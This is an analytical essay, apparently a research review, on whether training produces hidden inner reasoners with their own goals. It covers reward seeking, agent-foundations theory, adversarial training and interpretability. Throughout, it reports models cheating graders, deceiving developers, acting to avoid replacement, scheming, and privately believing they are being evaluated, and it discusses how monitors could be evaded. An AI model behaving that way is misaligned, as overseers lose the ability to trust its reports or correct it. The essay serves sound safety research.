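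Experiments on hidden triggers give this account some support. In an interview that Qureshi summarizes, the researcher Owain Evans described a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It usually behaved normally, but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food. It seems unlikely that the model does this because it imagines a grader who likes misbehaviour when the sea is mentioned.

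Other evidence favours a goal of pleasing the grader. OpenAI reports that several of its frontier models, at points during training, reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted. According to Betley, a study that gave models contrasting beliefs about a grader's preferences found that they followed those preferences more as reinforcement learning went on. A fixed habit wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about the grader. Betley replies, with about 30% confidence, that talk about the grader may be an all-purpose excuse that training has reinforced. One commenter thought this was part of the explanation, but pointed out that reasoning about graders also seems to earn more reward when no cheating is involved.

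Betley offers no new experiments and allows that both accounts may be right about different cases. Hacker-Opus fits either, because both predict a split between graded and ungraded situations. But neither account describes one hidden planner that uses good behaviour everywhere as a cover. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted by a commenter on Betley's post, describes a model that sought reward in the same way. When Anthropic used that model to watch for cheating, it didn't cover up for itself, whereas a downstream daemon would be expected to.

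### When training favours thinking about reward

A model can earn a high reward without reasoning about reward. Meinke (2026), in *Physics of RL*, gives a mathematical toy model of when training would favour such reasoning. In each environment, the system being trained either reasons about how to get reward or just tries to do the task. Each approach has its own level of skill and improves with use, and some of that improvement carries over to other environments. Training makes the more successful approach more common.

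Suppose that a system thinks about the grader in 1% of its attempts and succeeds in 60% of those, compared with 40% of the rest. If each round of training changes the two shares in proportion to their success, the odds of thinking about the grader grow by a factor of

0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5

per round, and after twelve rounds the system does so more than half the time. Meanwhile it is also getting better at doing the task directly. If it catches up early enough, the advantage disappears and thinking about the grader stays rare.

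The variety of training environments affects whether reasoning about the grader wins out over ordinary skills. Knowing how to stack parcels doesn't help in a programming test, but asking what the grader will count may help in both tasks. In Meinke's model, training can therefore reinforce this reasoning in every environment, while it reinforces each ordinary skill in only a few. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over, but some number was enough in every case Meinke simulated. Making the reasoning ten times rarer multiplies the required number of environments by a roughly constant factor.

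The conclusion depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Meinke assumes that thinking about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. He calls several of the other assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task directly doesn't make the system any better at the same task when it is thinking about reward. One commenter objected that the model ignores how much training it takes to learn a skill. If reasoning about reward only adds to ordinary skill in each environment, the same amount of training may improve performance more when it goes toward the ordinary skill. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* adds that the outcome can depend on which strategies a system tries first, since early successes reinforce themselves.

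Nobody has yet tested the predicted effect of variety. Hacker-Opus was trained in 80 environments and became a reward-seeker, but a test would have to compare it with models trained in fewer. The toy model in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues similarly implies that varied tasks favour models that search. If both predictions are right, the broad training that makes a model useful also makes it more likely to reason about its training.

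Meinke's reward-seekers aren't necessarily deceptive. In a reply to a commenter, Meinke accepts that one might behave well in a new situation, for example by asking what a good grader would reward there. A deceptive model also doesn't have to think about reward throughout its training. Another commenter imagined an AI that was supposed to promote dumbbells but came to want dumbbells with arms attached. It might behave deceptively because that would be a good way to get more of them.

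### Are the goals strange?

Taylor expected a trained system's inner reasoner to have a more or less random goal. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar claim in 2025, that gradient descent produces strange drives. They also expect a superintelligence with such drives to prefer a world that is worthless to humans, and to be able to bring it about.

Training on human text weakens the comparison with natural selection, because a language model learns concepts such as honesty and harm before it is trained as an assistant, and later training can tie its behaviour to those concepts. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a language model is like an actor or author who can produce many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots from science fiction. Assistant training then mostly selects and refines one of these characters. On this view, the assistant's aims would be recognizably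 human, because the character comes from text that people wrote.

Models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in other ways, which supports the idea that training produces human-like characters more than it supports random goals. If the weights had merely drifted, one would expect odd behaviour of all kinds. Instead, the models became deceptive and gave harmful advice, as one might expect of someone who writes insecure code on purpose. A human-like character can be a bad one, so this isn't very reassuring about safety, but it does make the failures easier to predict.

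The character is also only part of the system. Anthropic distinguishes personas from the AI that produces them, which may or may not work in a human-like way. According to Qureshi's summary of the interview with Evans, cheating may show a motive to maximize reward that training hasn't fully built into the assistant's character. Hacker-Opus could be an example, since it behaves well outside graded tasks. In tests, one OpenAI model's written reasoning about whether to cheat lapsed into repeated phrases with no clear meaning. This suggests that the underlying computation can be quite unlike human thought, but it doesn't show that the model has strange goals.

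Even if an AI's drives are strange, the rest of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't necessarily follow. Some image classifiers mistake a gorilla for a school bus after a change to the picture that people barely notice. These classifiers see very differently from people, yet they do reasonably well on ordinary new pictures. An AI could likewise have odd values that show up in rare situations without seizing power in the situations that matter. The case for catastrophe needs a further argument that the odd values would lead the AI to seize power in those situations.

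Yudkowsky and Soares's best answer is that a powerful AI will search for the option that best satisfies its drives, rather than meet situations at random, and a hard search tends to end up at extremes, where a small difference in values matters most. This is a good argument about an AI that tries to maximize something, but it is weaker for one that rules out certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, because that AI would be filtering its options instead of looking for the most obedient one. Similarly, a person with a slightly unusual idea of honesty may still be honest enough to work with. But an AI that also cares a great deal about some distant result might look for actions that the rule fails to cover, which is Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked neighbor problem again.

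The record so far is mildly encouraging. Models have cheated, deceived their developers and in some tests acted to avoid being replaced, but none is known to have reasoned that its values are alien to humans and it should therefore take over. If training normally produced strange drives, one might have expected an example by now. However, Taylor's reason for expecting random goals applies best to reasoners that hide them, so good behaviour is weak evidence against such goals.

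### Reasoning in readable text

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes hiding harder. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how much they depend on this reasoning. Its task uses a star-shaped map, with several branches of equal length leading away from the centre. The model receives the connections as a list and has to name the first step towards a given end point. Nothing near the centre shows which branch is correct, so the model has to trace the whole branch. With k branches, a guess is right with probability 1/k.

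When models had to answer immediately and were trained only on whether the answer was right, a tiny network learned to trace three steps, and the larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to trace five. Xu and colleagues couldn't train GPT-5.4, but it traced seven steps when given a few worked examples. Models that had learned five steps could then trace up to eight. When training let a model write out its steps, it learned to trace 20 after only 20 updates. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similarly short planning range during written reasoning, where a model's activations predicted the next two tokens fairly well but usually not the path beyond them.

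These limits concern what a model discovers when it is graded only on its final answer. Researchers had earlier trained even small networks to trace at least 15 steps internally by starting with easy cases, so the design of such networks does not rule out long hidden plans. But at present, a language model probably has to write down much of any long plan it makes.

Taylor's division into two levels doesn't cover this case. The reasoning comes from training, as subsystem reasoning does, and its designers don't know the algorithm that produces it. Yet they can read much of its content, which they couldn't do with AlphaGo's policy network. The text isn't a faithful report of everything that influences the model, as Claude Mythos 5 showed when its reasoning led it to conclude that the internet was a simulation. Its developers still had a record of the argument.

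Taylor was therefore right that training can produce planning that nobody programmed. The Sokoban agent is the clearest example, and the chess network is another good one. But the hidden plans researchers have found are short or confined to a game, and the evidence doesn't show that training will produce hidden reasoning as broad as a person's.

Learned goals can also differ from the intended ones. Hacker-Opus is the best evidence, although its developers chose tasks that invited cheating and the goal it learned was close to the score they used. The broader misbehaviour after narrow training looks more like playing a role than pursuing a goal, and the CoinRun agent may have learned only a habit. None of these experiments produced a downstream daemon with a lasting goal of its own.

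The evidence counts most against the claim that such goals are random. People can make sense of most of the wrong goals and roles found in language models so far, because either training rewarded them or they are common in human writing. This evidence may not apply to a future model that learns mainly from reward and less from people.

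## Whether a theory of ideal agents would help

If training will eventually produce capable reasoners with harmful goals of their own, safety researchers could study ideal reasoning, as HRAD recommends, or study trained networks and better ways to train them. Taylor set out the case for each in 2017, when she tried to explain MIRI's disagreement with Christiano. Both sides thought that a brute-force search for intelligent systems would tend to find ones with values unlike ours, that advanced agents would by default gather resources and deceive their operators, and that patching such faults one at a time would only lead to new ones. They disagreed about whether to align "messy" AI, such as the networks that gradient descent produces, or to develop a "principled" alternative.

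### Hidden confusion and missing feedback

According to Taylor, MIRI's researchers believed that one can often clear up a confusion by working out which algorithm would produce it. In her example, instead of arguing endlessly about whether they have free will, people can ask what sort of decision-making would feel free from the inside. She thought Daniel Dennett had largely answered that question. MIRI expected mainstream AI researchers to skip this step and leave the confusing part to a component that nobody understands.

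This matters more if the component may contain a reasoner with its own goals. Suppose the warehouse network has to judge whether a delivery plan will work but doesn't have time to check every route. If nobody knows what a sensible judgement looks like under that limit, it is hard to tell whether a strange answer is a good guess, a mistake or a deception. But people might learn to tell these apart without a general theory, by examining the network or by checking a few of its answers at length, as Christiano proposed.

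Taylor thought another of MIRI's ideas, about tasks that give a system no useful feedback, was particularly important. She calls a task a learning problem if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks of work. Forecasting next week's orders is a learning problem, but choosing a policy whose effects will take fifty years to appear is not, so training can't directly reward good choices of policy. People manage such tasks anyway, apparently because they have fairly simple rules of reasoning that carry over between subjects. For example, scientists make predictions about distant galaxies that they can observe only indirectly.

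Developers could find a system with rules like these through brute-force search, testing candidates on small tasks and hoping that what works there also works on large ones. The search might also find a daemon, like the civilizations inside Solomonoff induction. Developers who want an aligned AI need a safer way to give it equally good rules, or it will lose to rivals produced by a careless search.

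Christiano mostly agreed and favoured theoretical work on the problem, though he would have approached it quite differently from MIRI. Taylor thought this was a great deal of progress on the overall disagreement. She imagined that theorists might find an algorithm, even an impractical one, for finding simple rules of reasoning that generalize, and that Christiano's methods might then turn it into a competitive system built with deep learning. She admitted that this picture was vague.

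Views converged on the danger of hostile reasoners in induction, but not on decision theory. Taylor saw no clear argument that developers must solve decision theory before an AI can help people with their everyday aims, since people may not have a settled decision theory themselves.

### Is good reasoning tidy?

One reason to work on messy AI is that reasoning may be as hard to formalize as biology. Biology has some powerful general principles, such as evolution, but they don't explain most of the details of living things. Taylor noted that AI researchers had often tried to write down an idealized version of how people do something, much as MIRI did, and that this hadn't always led to the most capable systems. The success of deep learning suggested that systems usually do better when they learn rules of reasoning than when people program the rules.

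Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky's 2016 prediction that the techniques people can actually use in a safe AI will "probably have very simple cores", which take about three paragraphs to explain and look obvious afterwards. He compared them with Judea Pearl's causal models, where a simple central idea supports a large body of difficult theorems, and he didn't expect the complicated parts to carry over to real systems. His prediction is only about safety techniques, so it could be true even if every capable mind is untidy. Demski, whom Rice and Manheim also quote, doesn't believe that there is one true rationality to discover. He worked on agent foundations (another name for HRAD) because he was still confused about intelligence and agency, and safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while he was.

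People were still arguing about this in August 2026, when Richard Ngo published a long defence of agent foundations. Ngo had joined DeepMind in 2018 and was fairly dismissive of the subject for his first five years in AI safety. One reader replied that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, so any theory of it would depend on absurd simplifications. Ngo asked whether, before Newton, the reader would have thought physics too complicated for a law as simple as F = ma. He gave similar examples from Darwin, Turing and the theory of expected utility. He argued that the best theories are so simple that hardly anyone could have imagined them beforehand, so it is hard to tell a subject that nobody understands yet from one that is messy.

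Ngo's examples are a good reply to anyone who is certain that no theory exists, but they give little reason to expect one. He chose successes, and he accepts that other fields have stayed messy.

Chess offers a small test, because minimax is an ideal theory of how to play it. Minimax gives researchers a reason to search Leela's policy network for look-ahead, and they did find some. But they could not have predicted from minimax that a learned preference for safe play would sometimes override the look-ahead. If chess is a fair guide, a theory of ideal reasoning would help people search a network for planning, but would help much less in predicting what the network does.

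### Making training more robust

Christiano hoped to match any capable but unaligned system with an aligned one, or else to find a fundamental obstacle to doing so. He expected this strategy to work because most technical problems turn out to be either manageable or impossible for a reason people can identify. Statistics, for example, provides good guarantees for a model used on the same kind of data it was trained on. If the data are recognizably different, no such guarantee is possible, because a model that will work on the new data and one that will fail may look the same beforehand.

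In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, Christiano put the chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or better. MIRI thought his proposals only obscured the core difficulties of alignment, but he wasn't yet convinced that there was a deep core difficulty. He added that even bad news would be useful, since a really good argument that trial and error will fail could persuade developers not to rely on it.

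Inner reasoners are probably the hardest case for Christiano's programme. In February 2018, he wrote that the difficulty of ensuring good behaviour in the worst case was "one of the most likely reasons" that aligning prosaic AI might be impossible.

He was mainly interested in malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something bad. An example is a network that waits for the night shift and then locks out its supervisors. He was less concerned with benign failures, such as a warehouse robot stalling in thick dust. He wanted a system that never does anything its overseer would recognize as catastrophic, and he assumed that the overseer would be much smarter than the system, perhaps because the overseer was a person working with many AI assistants.

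One method is adversarial training, with a second system, the adversary, to find the failures. To show the difficulty, Christiano supposes that the Nth failure takes

2^N

seconds to find. If we count this from the start of the search, an adversary finds 24 failures in a year, because a year is a little less than 2^25 seconds. A million years of searching would find only 20 more, because a million is about 2^20. The world will put the system in far more situations than any adversary can try, so it may well be the world that finds the next failure.

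The adversary's job would be easier if it could describe a dangerous situation without producing it. In the RSA-2048 example, it could specify that the model sees the two prime factors, even though nobody knows them. Somebody would then have to work out what the model would do by examining its internals, since they couldn't run the test. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, presents relaxed adversarial training as the most promising approach to inner alignment.

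Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried ordinary adversarial training in 2022. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a language model generated continuations of a text, and a classifier was supposed to reject any in which somebody got injured. People used a special tool to search for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers used these to improve it. The experiment tested how far people can eliminate a fault that they can recognize. But an injury classifier doesn't try to hide its mistakes, as a downstream daemon might, so even complete success would be weak evidence that the method works on such a daemon.

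Developers could instead try to prove that no input leads to catastrophe. This would require an exact specification of what counts as catastrophic, which nobody has. Christiano suggested using a slow but trustworthy model of the overseer as the specification for a fast system, and repeating this to reach increasingly capable systems. The process has to start from something people already trust, and one of his suggestions was an "explicit simple core of reasoning". So if MIRI had found such a core, he might have been able to use it in his own programme.

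The last of Christiano's methods was to look inside the system. He imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from the humans' behaviour that they always solve problems faithfully, but if the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape. Christiano argued that a malign failure requires intelligence, and that only the parts of a network that do something during training can become intelligent. A network that would act against people under some condition is therefore probably checking for that condition during training, when people could detect the check. He also warned that if people train away every plot they find, the only plots left might be ones they can't understand.

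A reader of Christiano's 2018 argument liked the research but doubted that any of these methods could provide a guarantee. For example, the adversary would have to find every possible failure, and it would be very hard to know whether it had. Christiano agreed that all the methods were difficult but knew of no convincing reason they must fail. A theory of agents isn't obviously better, because it doesn't guarantee anything about a network until somebody can connect the theory to that network.

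### Three jobs for a theory

Rice and Manheim sort the arguments for research on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) by what the theory is supposed to do. The most modest argument, which they call *incidental utility*, is that the research produces some useful knowledge, whether or not it deserves priority. Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory helps people understand failures that flawed decision procedures could cause. The other three arguments are more ambitious because they all claim that advanced AI can't be aligned without this research. *Deconfusion* requires clearer thinking about agency but not necessarily a precise theory. *Precise specification* requires a theory exact enough to build one agent from the ground up, and *prediction* requires one that covers every agent.

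MIRI's staff mostly argued for deconfusion. Demski has said he expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rice and Manheim found nobody at MIRI who made the case for prediction, though critics such as Dewey seemed to have that case in mind. Its main defender was John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, who compares the theory he wants with statistical mechanics. In principle one could calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice people need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest.

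Rice and Manheim also combine the conditions under which HRAD would deserve priority. In symbols, their summary is

S ∧ ¬M ∧ (D ∨ (F ∧ U) ∨ P).

S means that AI safety matters, and M means that safety research based on machine learning is likely to succeed. D means that even an imprecise theory would help with alignment. F means that people can find a precise theory, and U means that they can use it to align AI. P means that people can find a theory that predicts any agent's behaviour.

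The concern about daemons bears mainly on ¬M. If training tends to produce reasoners that pass every test, alignment by machine learning is harder than it looks. But that wouldn't make a precise theory any easier to find or use, so the claims inside the brackets need separate support.

Daemons affect how useful each kind of theory would be. A theory for predicting agents' behavior would be the most useful, because people could apply it to whatever training produced. A theory for specifying agents precisely would help only if developers gave up opaque training.

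The argument about daemons most directly supports deconfusion, because it is hard to look for an inner reasoner without a clear idea of what an optimizer or a goal is. However, clearer concepts may not be enough. Rohin Shah argues that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise for anyone to build further theories on them. To protect people from daemons, researchers would have to use a definition of an optimizer to develop a test for one in a real network, and then a training method that avoids producing one. A vague definition might help them develop the test but not the training method.

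### The record since 2019

Agent theory has contributed more to how people think about inner goals than to any method for dealing with them. Ngo considers it a major insight that a trained system may have goals separate from its training objective, though the idea is now so familiar that it is hard to appreciate how new it was. One of his readers thought that ideas such as deception and inner misalignment owe more to theoretical safety research than to machine learning. But experimenters studied Leela and the Sokoban agent with probes and edited activations, which are machine-learning tools. There is no sign that logical induction or MIRI's decision theory has given anyone a way to detect or prevent an inner goal in a trained network.

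MIRI itself became pessimistic. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's new chief executive, quotes Soares's December 2020 judgment that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". That push focused more on engineering than HRAD did, so its failure isn't direct evidence against HRAD. But Bourgon also writes that alignment research, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was needed.

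MIRI announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and had become somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of frontier AI. Some alignment research continued, "though much less than before", according to a member of MIRI's communications team. Soares and Yudkowsky now think that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment.

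MIRI thought most other alignment researchers were avoiding the hard parts of the problem, and its change of course was not a concession that its critics were right about machine learning. The change still weakens the practical case for HRAD, because theorists had to find the theory before other people built AGI. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

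One person at MIRI who disagreed with the new priorities, and whose view Bourgon includes, thought that research was still what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could help provide theoretical frameworks for regulation. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. This praise concerns the team's influence on discussion, which few critics would deny.

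Language models have also led some people to reconsider the older disputes. One researcher, who had often warned about AI that misinterprets its instructions, came to think that these models support Christiano's side in some of his debates with Yudkowsky. The researcher hadn't expected it to be so easy to build a system that understands and cares about human requests as well as GPT-4 does, but limited this conclusion to systems of about that ability. A much smarter AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and OpenAI's later o1 model had already schemed to deceive people.

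Ngo's defence of agent foundations doesn't depend much on this record. He points out that safety researchers want their work to have predictably good effects on a transition unlike anything before it. Scientific theories sometimes hold far beyond the cases that inspired them, so he trusts them more than gradual improvements to existing systems. He thinks agent foundations is the only part of alignment research that consistently aims for such theories. The possibility of downstream daemons strengthens his argument, because a fix that works on a weak model may stop working on one that can recognize a test.

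The sharpest reply came from an early contributor to the field, who had found the main result behind a paper on programs that cooperate by proving things about each other, and so has no obvious reason to play down the field's importance. This contributor loves the work but sees little connection between it and aligning the AI that companies are now developing, and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy.

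Another reader doubted that theory has to come first, since people built steam engines more than a century before thermodynamics. A further reply pointed out that James Watt's improved engine relied on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat, so theory and engineering helped each other. This seems a better model for AI than either side's position, but it also suggests that theorists should spend much of their time working with real machine-learning systems.

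Other readers asked why a deep theory of intelligence wouldn't also help people build more dangerous AI. Ngo said he had some intuitions about why agent foundations helps safety more, but accepted that he still had to fill a gap in his argument. If the theory did reveal the principles of good reasoning, MIRI's hope that people would use them to build safer systems would depend on who used them first.

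### Reading the networks instead

The main rival to agent theory as a remedy for inner reasoners is interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks. Its researchers have become less ambitious too. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain that their team at Google DeepMind has largely moved from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate safety problems. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work, and now favours research likely to help with safety at once or within about 18 months.

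Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. So the limits on hidden planning seen in the earlier experiments may not last, and developers have more need to examine models' activations directly.

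Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe one way to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They start with two copies of a language model. The first, V, turns a list of activations h into a passage of text. The second, R, sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training pushes both copies to make

R(V(h))

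as close to h as possible, so V has to put useful information about h into words. When the researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed that somebody was evaluating it but didn't say so. They confirmed the findings by other methods.

People would want to know that about a possible downstream daemon, which has to recognize tests in order to pass them. But a model that believes it is being tested doesn't necessarily have bad intentions. The text may also be misleading, because training rewards V for helping R to reconstruct the activations and doesn't directly reward truthfulness. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

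Researchers have still learned more about what actual networks are doing from interpretability than from agent theory, without a theory of ideal reasoning or an agreed definition of a goal. A definition may become more important when they want to know whether a model has a lasting goal, since a single thought about a test or a reward doesn't show that it has one. They would have to find what stays the same across many situations, including some in which the goal isn't active. Theorists could help work out what to look for, then check their answers on networks like Leela and the Sokoban agent.
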